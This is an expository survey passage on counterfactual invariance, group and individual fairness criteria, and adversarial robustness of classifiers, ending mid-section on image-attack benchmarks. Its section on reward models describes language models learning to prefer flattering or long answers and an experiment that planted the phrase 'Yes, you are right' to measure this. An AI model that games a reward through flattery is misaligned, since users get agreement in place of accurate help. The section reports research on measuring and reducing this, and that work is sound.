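All the shop's examples passed the selection, which opens the path. Holding the votes fixed blocks it, so the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Here Veitch and colleagues must also assume that the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the rest of the text adds no information about the votes once the sentiment and the unaffected part are known. Otherwise, fixing the votes would open a new path through the overlap.

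Fairness researchers call f(X) ⊥ Z demographic parity and f(X) ⊥ Z | Y equalized odds. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a case in which a bank has data only on people who chose it because of their finances and a protected attribute. An invariant model must then satisfy Y ⊥ Z | f(X), which means that applicants with the same prediction repay equally often, regardless of their group.

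### Why the wrong penalty can do harm

These conditions involve only observed data, so an engineer can train a model to meet them. Veitch and colleagues add a weighted penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The marginal penalty compares the model's outputs for the two values of Z. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results.

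An example with film reviews shows why the choice matters. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of comedies and horror films, and critics liked 80 percent of the comedies but only 40 percent of the horror films. An invariant model predicts "good" for 90 percent of the favourable reviews and 20 percent of the unfavourable ones, in both genres. Its conditional penalty is zero, but it predicts "good" for 76 percent of comedies and 48 percent of horror films, so its marginal penalty is large.

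Training with the marginal penalty would push the model to close this gap. The model could do so by discarding information about the critic's opinion, which lowers accuracy, or by detecting the genre and predicting "good" more often for horror films. Predicting "good" for every favourable horror review and for 60 percent of the unfavourable ones would bring horror up to 76 percent as well. This would make the penalty much smaller, but it would also introduce the influence of genre that the penalty was meant to remove. An unfavourable review would be three times as likely to get the wrong prediction if it was about a horror film.

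The conditional penalty can be just as wrong for the shop. Among reviews with many votes, one on a dull topic probably got them from generous book buyers, who also tend to be positive. Topic and sentiment are then associated once the votes are fixed, so the penalty would discourage a model from using the topic.

### Predictions for a changed population

Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about accuracy on new data from populations that have the same causal graph and the same overall proportion of each label, but differ in the confounder or the selection rule. In the film example, suppose critics in the new population like 40 percent of comedies and 80 percent of horror films, but still like 60 percent of films overall. The invariant model classifies 86 percent of reviews correctly both before and after the change (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8). A model that had learned to expect positive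 reviews of comedies would do worse after the change.

Their theorem states that, in such a setting, the invariant model with the lowest error on the training population also has the lowest error of all invariant models on the new one. When the label influences the text, this holds without further assumptions. When the text influences the label, the association must be purely spurious, and there must be either selection or confounding but not both. With confounding, the effects of the unaffected part of the text and the confounder on the label must also be additive. This condition would fail if book buyers and shoe buyers valued different topics, because a change in the mix of buyers would then change which topics predicted votes.

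The best invariant model can perform worse than a model that is not invariant. Suppose the phrase "laughed until I cried" appears in a review exactly when the film is a comedy and the critic liked it. In any population, every review containing the phrase is then favourable. But changing the film's genre would remove the phrase, so a model that is invariant to genre must ignore it. If the phrase is the only input, the invariant model must always give the same output, and a model that uses the phrase always does better.

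Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant model at least minimises the worst error over all the populations in question if, in addition to the conditions above, the association is purely spurious, the overlap adds no information about the label beyond the attribute and the unaffected part, and every value of the attribute occurs with at least two different labels. This is because any model that gains by using genre in one population must lose in another where the association is reversed.

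### BERT on product reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested these predictions in 2021 on BERT, a small language model by current standards, so their figures are now of historical interest. In one experiment, they predicted whether Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery had high ratings. For each review, they tossed a coin to decide which of two meaningless suffixes to attach to common words such as "the". They then sampled the reviews so that the coin and the rating agreed only 30 percent of the time. Swapping the suffixes in a review gives its exact counterfactual. Since the reviewer's rating influences the text, the conditional penalty is the one that matches this causal structure.

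The conditional penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4 percent with little effect on accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8 percent. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the output probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

Other experiments used real associations in the reviews. One model predicted helpful votes, which the text influences, and another predicted whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which influences the text. The attribute was sentiment, and the star rating served as a proxy for it. The researchers replaced positive adjectives in reviews with negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the matching penalty made the model less sensitive to these swaps. On the "Clothing" task, the marginal penalty made it more sensitive, as one would expect from the film example.

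They then varied the association between sentiment and label. Sentiment and label agreed in 30 percent of the training reviews. On test data where they agreed in 80 percent, the ordinary model for helpful votes did worse than chance. Models with a low value of the matching penalty did better on such data but somewhat worse on data like the training set, where the association was useful.

The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not" are much more often contradictions, and a model can learn to rely on such words. Annotators were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label influenced the text. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal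 penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, which made it perfectly invariant but wrong on every pair in some groups.

### One hundred people and one hundred flips

The penalties enforce patterns that follow from invariance, but a model can show these patterns without being invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how far from invariant such a model can be.

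Their example uses the logical operation exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a loan, and the bank's model uses only their jobs as input. It approves bus drivers and refuses nurses. Half of each sex is of type A and half of type B, but nobody can observe the types. Type A men become drivers and type A women become nurses, while for type B it is the other way round. Someone is therefore a driver when exactly one of the statements "is a woman" and "is of type A" is true.

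| 25 people each | Job | Decision | Job if their sex had been different | Decision in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, type A | Driver | Approve | Nurse | Refuse |
| Men, type B | Nurse | Refuse | Driver | Approve |
| Women, type A | Nurse | Refuse | Driver | Approve |
| Women, type B | Driver | Approve | Nurse | Refuse |

The model approves 25 of the 50 men and 25 of the 50 women, so its decisions are independent of sex. Yet all 100 decisions would have been different if the applicant's sex had been different. Suppose drivers repay more often than nurses, to the same extent for both sexes. The decisions are then useful and also independent of sex given repayment, so the model passes the conditional test as well. Changing the first name on the form would not reveal the effect of sex either, because the model never sees the name.

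The same data could have come from a population in which 50 people would be drivers and 50 would be nurses whatever their sex, so no decision would flip. Mixing the two populations gives any flip rate in between. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often individual predictions flip.

The approval rate can limit the share of decisions that would flip if applicants' sex were changed, which independence alone does not. Their formula for this simple case, with no confounding, implies that if the model approves 10 percent of men and 10 percent of women, at most 20 percent of decisions can flip. At that maximum, everyone the model now approves would lose the loan and an equal share of people would gain it. For a bank that approves half of its applicants, the bound is 100 percent, so it gives no protection.

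A randomized experiment can fail to show whether a model is invariant to an attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives an example with continuous values, in reply to a claim by Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) that the two criteria are basically equivalent. Suppose a model scores each applicant by how many standard deviations their income lies above the average for their own sex, and incomes follow a Gaussian distribution. The scores then have the same distribution for men and women. A man who scores 1 would have scored ρ on average as a woman, where ρ is the correlation between people's incomes as men and as women. The model is invariant if ρ is 1, but not if ρ is −1, since he would then have scored −1. Even if an experimenter could assign sex at random, they would see only one of each person's two incomes, so ρ would remain unknown.

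*DISCO* (2025) proves that, within an assumed causal graph, independence given the label removes certain counterfactual effects on a model's predictions. This doesn't contradict the point above, because those effects are differences between probabilities, which can be zero even when individual predictions flip in opposite directions.

### How rare exact invariance is

Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models whose variables are all discrete, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing the attribute influences. "Almost all" means that if one picked the probabilities in the causal model at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exception would be zero. So if sex influences every field on the loan form, a model that is invariant to sex must give everyone the same output.

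In exceptional cases, a model can be invariant to an attribute that influences its input. Suppose a field on a form contains 0 or 1 for a man, and being a woman adds exactly 2. A model that uses only whether the number is odd is invariant to sex. If being a woman added 3 instead of 2 for even one person in a million, the invariance would no longer be exact.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem, which counts a model with one flip in a million as a failure, just like a model that always flips. How much the theorem matters also depends on how one divides the input into variables. If a whole Amazon review is one variable, the suffix experiment is an exception, because the researchers' program changed only suffixes, which a model can ignore. A name swap is similar. The theorem is more worrying for an attribute such as sex, which may influence jobs, incomes and working hours in ways that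 nobody designed.

Anthis and Veitch prove a more hopeful result, that in suitable causal graphs a model is counterfactually invariant if and only if it shows the matching pattern. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, never because causal effects happen to cancel out. This assumption excludes the loan example, where sex affects everyone's job but the effects cancel exactly across the group.

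Researchers commonly defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation has probability zero in a randomly chosen model. Fawkes and Evans use the same kind of argument to advise against assuming faithfulness, since among the discrete models that already satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have probability zero. The defence is least convincing for a model trained with a penalty, which is not randomly chosen because training favours outputs whose group differences cancel. Silva similarly compares building a predictor to satisfy independence with creating an unfaithful distribution. Independence is therefore better evidence of invariance in a model that was not trained to satisfy it.

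These results are consistent with the drop in flips that Veitch and colleagues measured. In their experiments, the model could satisfy the penalty by ignoring a few words, and training apparently led it to do so. The proofs show that this isn't guaranteed elsewhere, and without counterfactual pairs there is no way to check whether it has happened.

### Adding assumptions or data

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024) respond with a weaker definition and stronger assumptions in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. They require that, among people who share certain observed facts, the distribution of outputs would be the same whatever value the attribute had been set to. If sex is the only observed fact, the loan model meets this requirement because half of each sex would be approved either way. If the facts include all the model's inputs, the requirement becomes as strict as the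 original one.

Their theorem gives a condition that guarantees this kind of invariance, assuming that the causal graph is known and that hidden influences leave a distinct trace, so that one could work out a person's type from their sex and job. In the loan case, the prediction must be independent of sex and job together, given the other relevant fields. The driver-or-nurse model fails this condition, as it should, because its output depends entirely on the job. But the condition is severe. A fixed rule whose only inputs are sex, job and those other fields must ignore both sex and job to satisfy it exactly, which is very close to what Fawkes and Evans found.

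In practice, Quinzan and colleagues use a penalty that measures how far a model is from meeting the condition, and accept some dependence in exchange for accuracy. They suggest first deciding how much accuracy to give up, for example 5 percent, and then weighting the penalty as heavily as that limit allows. On simulated data, where they could compute the counterfactuals, lower penalty values went with less variation between a person's counterfactual outputs. On census data, with gender and age as the attributes, a model with almost no such variation was about as accurate as one that left out everything the attributes influence. The counterfactuals for the census data came from an estimated causal model, so this result depends on that model being right.

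*Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) traces the difficulty of recovering counterfactuals to transformations that leave the observed data unchanged. Suppose scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whichever value the attribute takes. A person who scores 0.9 might also have scored 0.9 with the other value, or might have scored 0.1. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses this example to show that identical data can be consistent with different counterfactuals. The data cannot distinguish the two cases because reversing a uniform distribution gives the same distribution. If scores in some region clustered near 1, reversal would move the cluster near 0 and no longer fit the data. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* proves that, if the attribute acts through the same one-to-one mapping in every subgroup, the data determine the counterfactuals exactly when no data-preserving transformation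 remains.

*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) reaches a similar result with data from two additional environments. Within the paper's class of causal models, all models that fit the original data and the data from both environments give the same counterfactual answers. Both results assume that the mechanism stays the same across groups or environments, which a bank would have to defend before using them.

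### Later uses of the penalties

Engineers have since applied the penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model may learn to prefer long or flattering answers because human raters often did. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) penalised dependence on such attributes, but acknowledged that independence is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. In one test, they made 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training pairs begin with "Yes, you are right." They trained a language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.67 percent of prompts. This fell to 62.64 percent with the marginal penalty and to 19.78 percent with a penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected answers.

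The advantage of separate penalties fits the theory, since the researchers chose the phrase according to which answer was preferred. The advantage did not carry over to film reviews, where average accuracy on reviews that didn't mention the concept was 74.4 percent with the ordinary reward model, 87.9 percent with the marginal penalty and about 61 percent with the separate one. The test of flattery is also narrow. The user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so the experiment measured how often the model used a stock phrase, not whether it would agree with a mistake.

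*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score hardly changed with the length of mathematical answers. The averages for different lengths had a standard deviation of 0.03. This is again a pattern across groups of answers, so it doesn't show how lengthening a particular answer would affect its score.

A pattern in observed data can also serve as a first screen. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding words or other surface features that a text classifier wrongly relies on. The method selects texts in which a feature is present but the label usually associated with it is wrong, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the feature is absent. It generates counterfactual texts, which is more demanding, only for features that pass this check. This saves work, but the screen would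 miss a feature whose effects cancel out across the selected texts.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to data from several sources. Suppose a hospital supplies clinical notes that staff picked because they were likely to mention drug abuse. A model may learn to recognise that hospital's style and predict drug abuse from it, and will then predict too many cases when the hospital later sends ordinary notes. Tan and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those of Veitch and colleagues, an invariant model's average error stays constant when the link between source and label changes, as long as the overall share of each label stays the same. They also compared nineteen training methods, including several that penalise dependence on the source. Ordinary training was vulnerable to changes in the link between source and label, and simply removing that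 correlation from the training data remained a strong baseline.

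## How the two kinds of stability relate to definitions of fairness

Both kinds of stability have counterparts in research on fair algorithms. Individual fairness applies the idea behind perturbation robustness to pairs of people, requiring that similar people get similar predictions. Counterfactual fairness is counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute such as race or sex. Differences between groups, such as a gap in approval rates between men and women, are much easier to measure than either kind of fairness. Researchers therefore want to know when a comparison of groups can show whether a model treats individuals fairly.

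### Similar people, similar treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) define individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their model M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. Here d measures how much the two people differ for the task at hand, and D measures how much their outcome probabilities differ. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the plain difference between their chances of approval. The requirement is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1.

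Suppose a bank approves Daniel with probability 0.62 and another applicant, Maria, with probability 0.55. The gap is 0.07, so the model passes if the distance between the two applicants is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.05. Whether these probabilities are fair therefore depends on how similar the applicants are.

The choice of D also affects which pairs count as close. If D is the plain difference, chances of 0.06 and 0.01 are closer than 0.62 and 0.55, although one person in the first pair is six times as likely to get the loan as the other. Dwork and colleagues also offer a distance based on the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome. This distance is 0.17 for the second pair, Daniel and Maria, and 1.79 for the first.

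A model that gives everybody the same chance always meets the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the model that serves the bank best among those that meet it. Linear programming can find this model efficiently.

Because the condition has the same form as a robustness condition, some mathematics carries over, such as Yeom and Fredrikson's use of randomized smoothing. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Lipschitz constant also limits how sensitive a text classifier's output can be to any single input feature.

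However, the two distances serve different purposes. An engineer testing an image classifier needs a distance only to keep changes too small to matter, and can ignore pairs of images that are farther apart. Individual fairness covers every pair of people, so its distance has to reflect who deserves similar treatment. Raw data may be a poor guide to that. Suppose two loan applicants are equally likely to repay, but one has a twenty-year credit history and the other moved to the country last year and has none. Their forms differ so much that a robustness test would never compare them, and a distance computed from the forms would let the bank treat them very differently.

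Dwork and colleagues describe a similar problem in recruitment. In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in another group it is the other way round. An employer who recruits only from finance gets the most talented students from one group and the less talented from the other. An appropriate distance would put each group's engineering students close to the other group's finance students, so whoever sets it must know which group people belong to. Dwork and colleagues also consider deliberately changing the distance, on the view that existing measures miss potential that some people lacked the resources to develop. Even with lower scores, the strongest members of a disadvantaged group would then count as similar to the strongest members of the other group.

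They imagine a regulator imposing the distance or a civil rights organisation proposing it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also admit that justifying a distance is one of the hardest parts of their framework. Yeom and Fredrikson suggest starting from the model instead, working out which distance it implies and then asking whether that distance is reasonable. For a linear score, the implied distance multiplies the difference in each feature by the size of that feature's weight. If a bank's score rises by 0.00001 per dollar of income and by 0.02 per year in the current job, the bank is treating one year in the job as equivalent to 2,000 dollars of income. People can debate whether that is reasonable without understanding the rest of the model.

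### What Daniel would have earned as a woman

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a predictor fair if, given what we know about a person, the distribution of predictions would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. To check this, one needs a causal model with an equation for each variable. Suppose the bank computes its score as 0.16 + 0.00001 × income, approves everyone at 0.60 or above, and never sees the applicant's sex. Suppose also that

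income = 40,000 + 6,000 (for men only) + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects income, such as experience, and doesn't depend on sex. The calculation for Daniel, who earns 48,000 dollars and scores 0.64, has three steps:

1. Abduction infers the unobserved part from the facts. Since 48,000 = 46,000 + U, Daniel's U is 2,000.
2. Intervention changes his sex to female and leaves U alone.
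3. Prediction recomputes everything that follows. As a woman, Daniel would have earned 42,000 dollars and scored 0.58, so the bank would have refused the loan.

If the facts don't determine U exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution for U, and the last step gives a distribution of predictions.

This model is unfair by the definition even though its data contain no column for sex, because sex affects income and the model uses income. A test that changes only one field, like the name swap, would miss this. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a loan applicant who has a 60 percent chance of approval. Changing only the applicant's gender ignores its effects on other features.

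The swap test can also fail a model that is counterfactually fair. Suppose the bank adds 6,000 dollars to every woman's income before it computes the score. Daniel and his female counterfactual now both score 0.64, because her income of 42,000 plus 6,000 equals his 48,000. But if a tester changes the sex on Daniel's form and leaves his income at 48,000, the score rises to 0.70. The edited form describes a woman with a U of 8,000, who is not Daniel's counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues stress this difference between comparing two versions of one person and comparing two people who happen to have the same data.

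Ordinary training sometimes produces the correction. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A linear model that uses only the car's colour sets higher premiums for this group. If race is added as an input, the model learns a weight on race that exactly cancels the effect of race on colour, so its predictions depend only on aggressiveness.

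This works because race has no effect on accidents in the example. Income presumably does help people repay, so ordinary training would not add 6,000 dollars to women's incomes. If the bank adds it anyway, it gives equal scores to people who may not be equally likely to repay. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence because the difference in income may itself result from unfair treatment. They concede that the policy may seem unfair to banks, but argue that it could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women.

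"Counterfactual Fairness" measures how much accuracy counterfactually fair models lose, using data on 21,790 American law students. The models predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. The typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.873 for a model that also used race and sex, 0.894 for one that left them out, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. Those two models are fair only if the causal equations they assume are right.

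People may also regard some effects of an attribute as acceptable. Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women applied to more competitive courses than men. Suppose an easy course admits 60 percent of its applicants, a hard one admits 20 percent, and neither favours men or women. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women choose the easy course, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. Counterfactual fairness fails, because some women would have chosen the easy course had they been men. A path-specific version holds each person's choice of course fixed and forbids only the remaining effects of sex. Somebody has to decide which paths from sex to admission are acceptable, and the answer may depend on, for instance, whether women chose their courses freely.

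Testers rarely have a causal model. In *fAux*, Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022) avoid needing one by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the same inputs. They then check whether the small input changes that most affect this prediction also affect the score. This replaces a counterfactual question with one about small changes. However, the second model learns any correlation between the inputs and sex, so the test can't distinguish a difference in income caused by sex from one merely correlated with it.

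### Equal rates between groups

For a bank, demographic parity means approving the same share of each group. Equalized odds means doing so separately among people who would repay and among people who would not. (The names vary. Krishna and colleagues use "statistical parity", a common synonym for demographic parity, for the condition that swapping the protected column changes nothing.)

The invariant model in the earlier film-review example meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it predicts "good" for 76 percent of comedy reviews and 48 percent of horror reviews. The 28-point gap equals the difference between the model's rates of "good" predictions for favourable and unfavourable reviews (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7) times the difference between the genres' shares of favourable reviews (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4). By the same arithmetic, when groups repay loans at different rates, a model can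 meet both criteria only if it approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay.

The film-review model also fails calibration, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in both groups. When the model predicts "good", it is right for 95 percent of comedy reviews but only 75 percent of horror reviews. Anthis and Veitch cite earlier proofs that no model can meet all three criteria at once, except in unusual cases such as perfect prediction or groups with equal repayment rates.

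Dwork and colleagues argue that demographic parity can hide blatant unfairness to individuals. A bank could approve the 50 most reliable men and the 50 least reliable women, and later use the women's defaults to justify no longer lending to women. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, reply that choosing the most accurate model among those that meet parity largely prevents this, because choosing women carelessly lowers accuracy. They don't claim that this solves another problem Dwork and colleagues raise, which is that parity for women as a whole doesn't guarantee parity for smaller groups of women.

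### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

In the causal model of Daniel's income, any score that depends only on U is counterfactually fair. Since U has the same distribution among men and women, the score does too, and the bank approves both at the same rate. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity whenever the unobserved variables are independent of the protected attribute. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same for a university admissions model without confounding. Under these conditions, a gap in approval rates is evidence against counterfactual fairness.

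Silva agrees that this holds in the simplest setting but says it does not hold in general. Suppose the protected attribute is religion, and the region where people were born influences both their religion and their income. A model that uses only region of birth is counterfactually fair, because a different religion would not have changed where somebody was born. But if the model favours one region, it also favours the religion that is more common there. Kusner and colleagues would answer that region of birth should also be treated as protected, because they recommend this for anything that influences a protected attribute.

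The more serious disagreement is about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter hold that anyone can trivially modify a model that meets demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. In their proof, they treat the model's output as the unobserved variable U and define a new model that outputs U. By assumption, U has the same distribution in every group, and changing a person's sex leaves it unchanged.

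The earlier example of bus drivers and nurses shows the flaw in this argument. That model met demographic parity, although changing a person's sex would have flipped every decision. Yet the proof implies that the decision itself measures some inner quality that sex doesn't affect. Silva calls this kind of mistake reification, treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause.

Rosenblatt and Witter say they assume the analyst can choose the causal model. They also cite other researchers' result that demographic parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the model and the causes. So the two sides disagree more about the definition's purpose than about the mathematics. Silva has the better case, because a bank that could choose its causal model after making its decisions could clear itself of any charge of unfairness as long as its approval rates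 were equal.

Silva also gives a condition under which the converse is true. If the variables are Gaussian and being a man adds exactly 6,000 dollars to everyone's income, a linear score that uses sex and income and meets demographic parity must depend only on U. The same score may be unfair to individuals if the amount varies from person to person.

Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school study. They compared Kusner and colleagues' methods with simple rescaling, which gives each student the grade that someone at the same rank has in the whole population.

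| Method | Typical error | Sign of a difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each student's underlying knowledge | 0.936 | No (p = 0.95) |
| Use what race and sex leave unexplained in the scores | 0.908 | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Rescale, assuming a Gaussian distribution | 0.919 | No (p = 0.98) |
| Rescale, with no assumed distribution | 0.921 | No (p = 0.998) |

Using the unexplained part of the scores gave the smallest error of the four, but that part was not independent of race and sex, so the method's causal assumption fails on these data. Demographic parity is useful as a check on the causal model. Rescaling also keeps students in the same order within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider more transparent. But, as in Silva's example of incomes measured against the average for each sex, rescaling is counterfactually fair only if people would have kept their rank in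 another group.

An example from Kusner and colleagues shows that their 2017 definition is weaker than exact counterfactual invariance. A model predicts success for short people with charm and for tall people without it, and each person has an even chance of having charm. Short and tall people are therefore equally likely to receive a favourable prediction, so the model meets the definition. But if a person's charm is held fixed, changing their height always reverses the prediction. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version that would exclude this model, but prefer their own.

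### When the criteria coincide

Anthis and Veitch offer a way to choose between the group criteria. They show that the cause of bias in the data determines which criterion, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness:

- Measurement error corresponds to demographic parity. For example, race might affect whether the police record a crime but not whether somebody commits one.
- Selection on the label corresponds to equalized odds. For example, a hospital's data may include only people who had laboratory tests, and both illness and social status may make testing more likely.
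- Selection on the predictors corresponds to calibration, as in the earlier case of a bank that has data only on people who chose it.

Besides faithfulness, these equivalences require that the protected attribute not affect the part of the input that influences the label. The loan example violates this condition if sex affects income and income affects repayment.

To test the theory, Anthis and Veitch took census data on income, added an artificial protected attribute, and introduced each kind of bias in turn. Their fair model predicts each person's label as if they belonged to one group, then as if they belonged to the other, and averages the two predictions, weighted by group size. The table shows the remaining gaps between groups, in percentage points.

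| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.05 | 9.06 | 81.58 |
| Selection on the label | 13.21 | 0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on the predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

In each case, the fair model almost exactly meets the criterion the theory predicts and clearly fails the other two. An auditor who checked equalized odds on data with measurement error would have rejected a fair model.

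Anthis and Veitch also dispute that fairness must reduce accuracy. With measurement error, the fair model was 77.0 percent accurate on the biased data, compared with 82.8 percent for an ordinary model. On data without the bias, the fair model was 82.0 percent accurate and the ordinary model 80.3 percent. With selection on the label, the fair model was 1.6 points behind on the biased data and 1.0 point ahead on the unbiased data. With selection on the predictors, the two models were about equally accurate on both. These results support the theory, but the researchers had introduced the bias themselves and knew its cause. A bank would have to work out the cause from other evidence before choosing a fairness criterion.

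### Alike overall or alike within a group

Individual fairness can conflict with demographic parity even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a lender shows people one of two loan offers, and the better offer goes to people with good credit. With 1,000 people, the numbers could be as follows:

| | Poor credit | Good credit |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 |
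| Majority | 90 | 810 |

Suppose the distance is 0 between people with the same credit and 1 between people with different credit. The lender's policy is individually fair, but 10 percent of the minority and 90 percent of the majority see the better offer. Let p be the chance of the better offer for people with poor credit and q the chance for people with good credit. Demographic parity requires 0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q, which means that p = q, so the lender would have to ignore credit.

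Giving up parity is also risky, because the lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting advertisement that would drive away 90 percent of the minority but only 10 percent of the majority.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that if no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap between groups that an individually fair model can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. Here, 80 percent of the minority would have to move a distance of 1, so the gap can reach 80 points. If good and poor credit were only 0.25 apart, the gap could be at most 20 points.

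Xu and Strohmer study the conflict in models that meet parity with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They use the example of a university that predicts students' final grades. Suppose it has equal numbers of men and women, and the predictions average 3.0 for men and 3.4 for women, with the same spread. The most accurate correction raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2. A man and a woman who both started at 3.2 now get 3.4 and 3.0. If the distance between two students is the difference between their original predictions, this pair is at distance zero, so a Lipschitz condition requires them to get the same outcome, however large the constant. Xu and Strohmer prove that, under mild assumptions, this conflict arises whenever the original predictions don't already meet parity. A partial correction doesn't avoid the conflict.

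A looser version of individual fairness does leave room for compromise. Suppose students whose original predictions differ by less than 0.1 must receive corrected predictions less than 0.3 apart. The full correction can leave them almost 0.5 apart. Half the correction keeps them within the limit and reduces the gap between men and women from 0.4 to 0.2.

The conflict also depends on the choice of distance. Suppose two students count as similar when they have the same rank among students of their own sex. The full correction then treats similar students identically. The man and woman who both started at 3.2 are no longer similar, since he was above the average for men and she was below the average for women. Dwork and colleagues suggest changing the distance in this way for a group that has had fewer opportunities. The theorem does not determine which distance is right, and therefore does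 not determine whether the corrected grades are unfair to anyone.

### Decisions that are easier to overturn for one group

Perturbation robustness can differ between groups. Suppose a bank approves equal shares of men and women and is equally accurate for both, but the approved men score about 0.68 and the approved women about 0.62. The cutoff is 0.60, and the score changes by 0.00001 per dollar of income. If a clerk records an income 3,000 dollars too low, the score drops by 0.03, which is enough to reject the approved women but not the approved men. Demographic parity and equalized odds would not reveal this difference, because they compare only the decisions the bank made.

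Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) call such a difference robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. They estimated how far images lay from a classifier's decision boundary, using both deliberate attacks and smoothing certificates. In almost all the cases they studied, including photographs of faces, the classifier was less robust for some subgroup than for the others. Being closer to the boundary is a disadvantage only for people who have received a good outcome. For a refused applicant just below the cutoff, a small error may be enough to get them approved.

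## Experiments with small changes to images

Certificates cover only small radii, but experiments can test larger changes. The experimenter takes an image that the model classifies correctly, limits how far it may change, and searches within that limit for an adversarial example, which is a version that the model misclassifies.

### Searching for the worst change

The most common limit applies to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, each value may usually move by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. For a photograph of a horse, a standard search (projected gradient descent) has four steps:

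1. It adds a small random change to the photograph.
2. It works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make "horse" less likely, and moves each value slightly in that direction.
3. It pulls back any value that has moved by more than 8/255.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, perhaps 10 or 40 times.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after a search for small changes that cause errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this is an upper bound, because a better search might find errors on more images. Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound. To make results comparable, researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

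Christian Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2013, with changes too small for people to notice. The main defence since then has been adversarial training, which runs the search during training and teaches the model to classify the altered images correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a min-max problem:

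min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss, which is large when the network gives the label y a low probability. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the search finds. With a ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual. The label y stays fixed during the search, so the formula assumes that no permitted change can turn a picture of a horse into a picture of anything else.

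### The best results so far

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy is often zero. Salvatore and colleagues examined one ordinary network that correctly classified 94.78 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none under attack. Bunzel (2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench*, using results from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model for each test. The last column gives the highest accuracy of any ordinary model on unaltered images.

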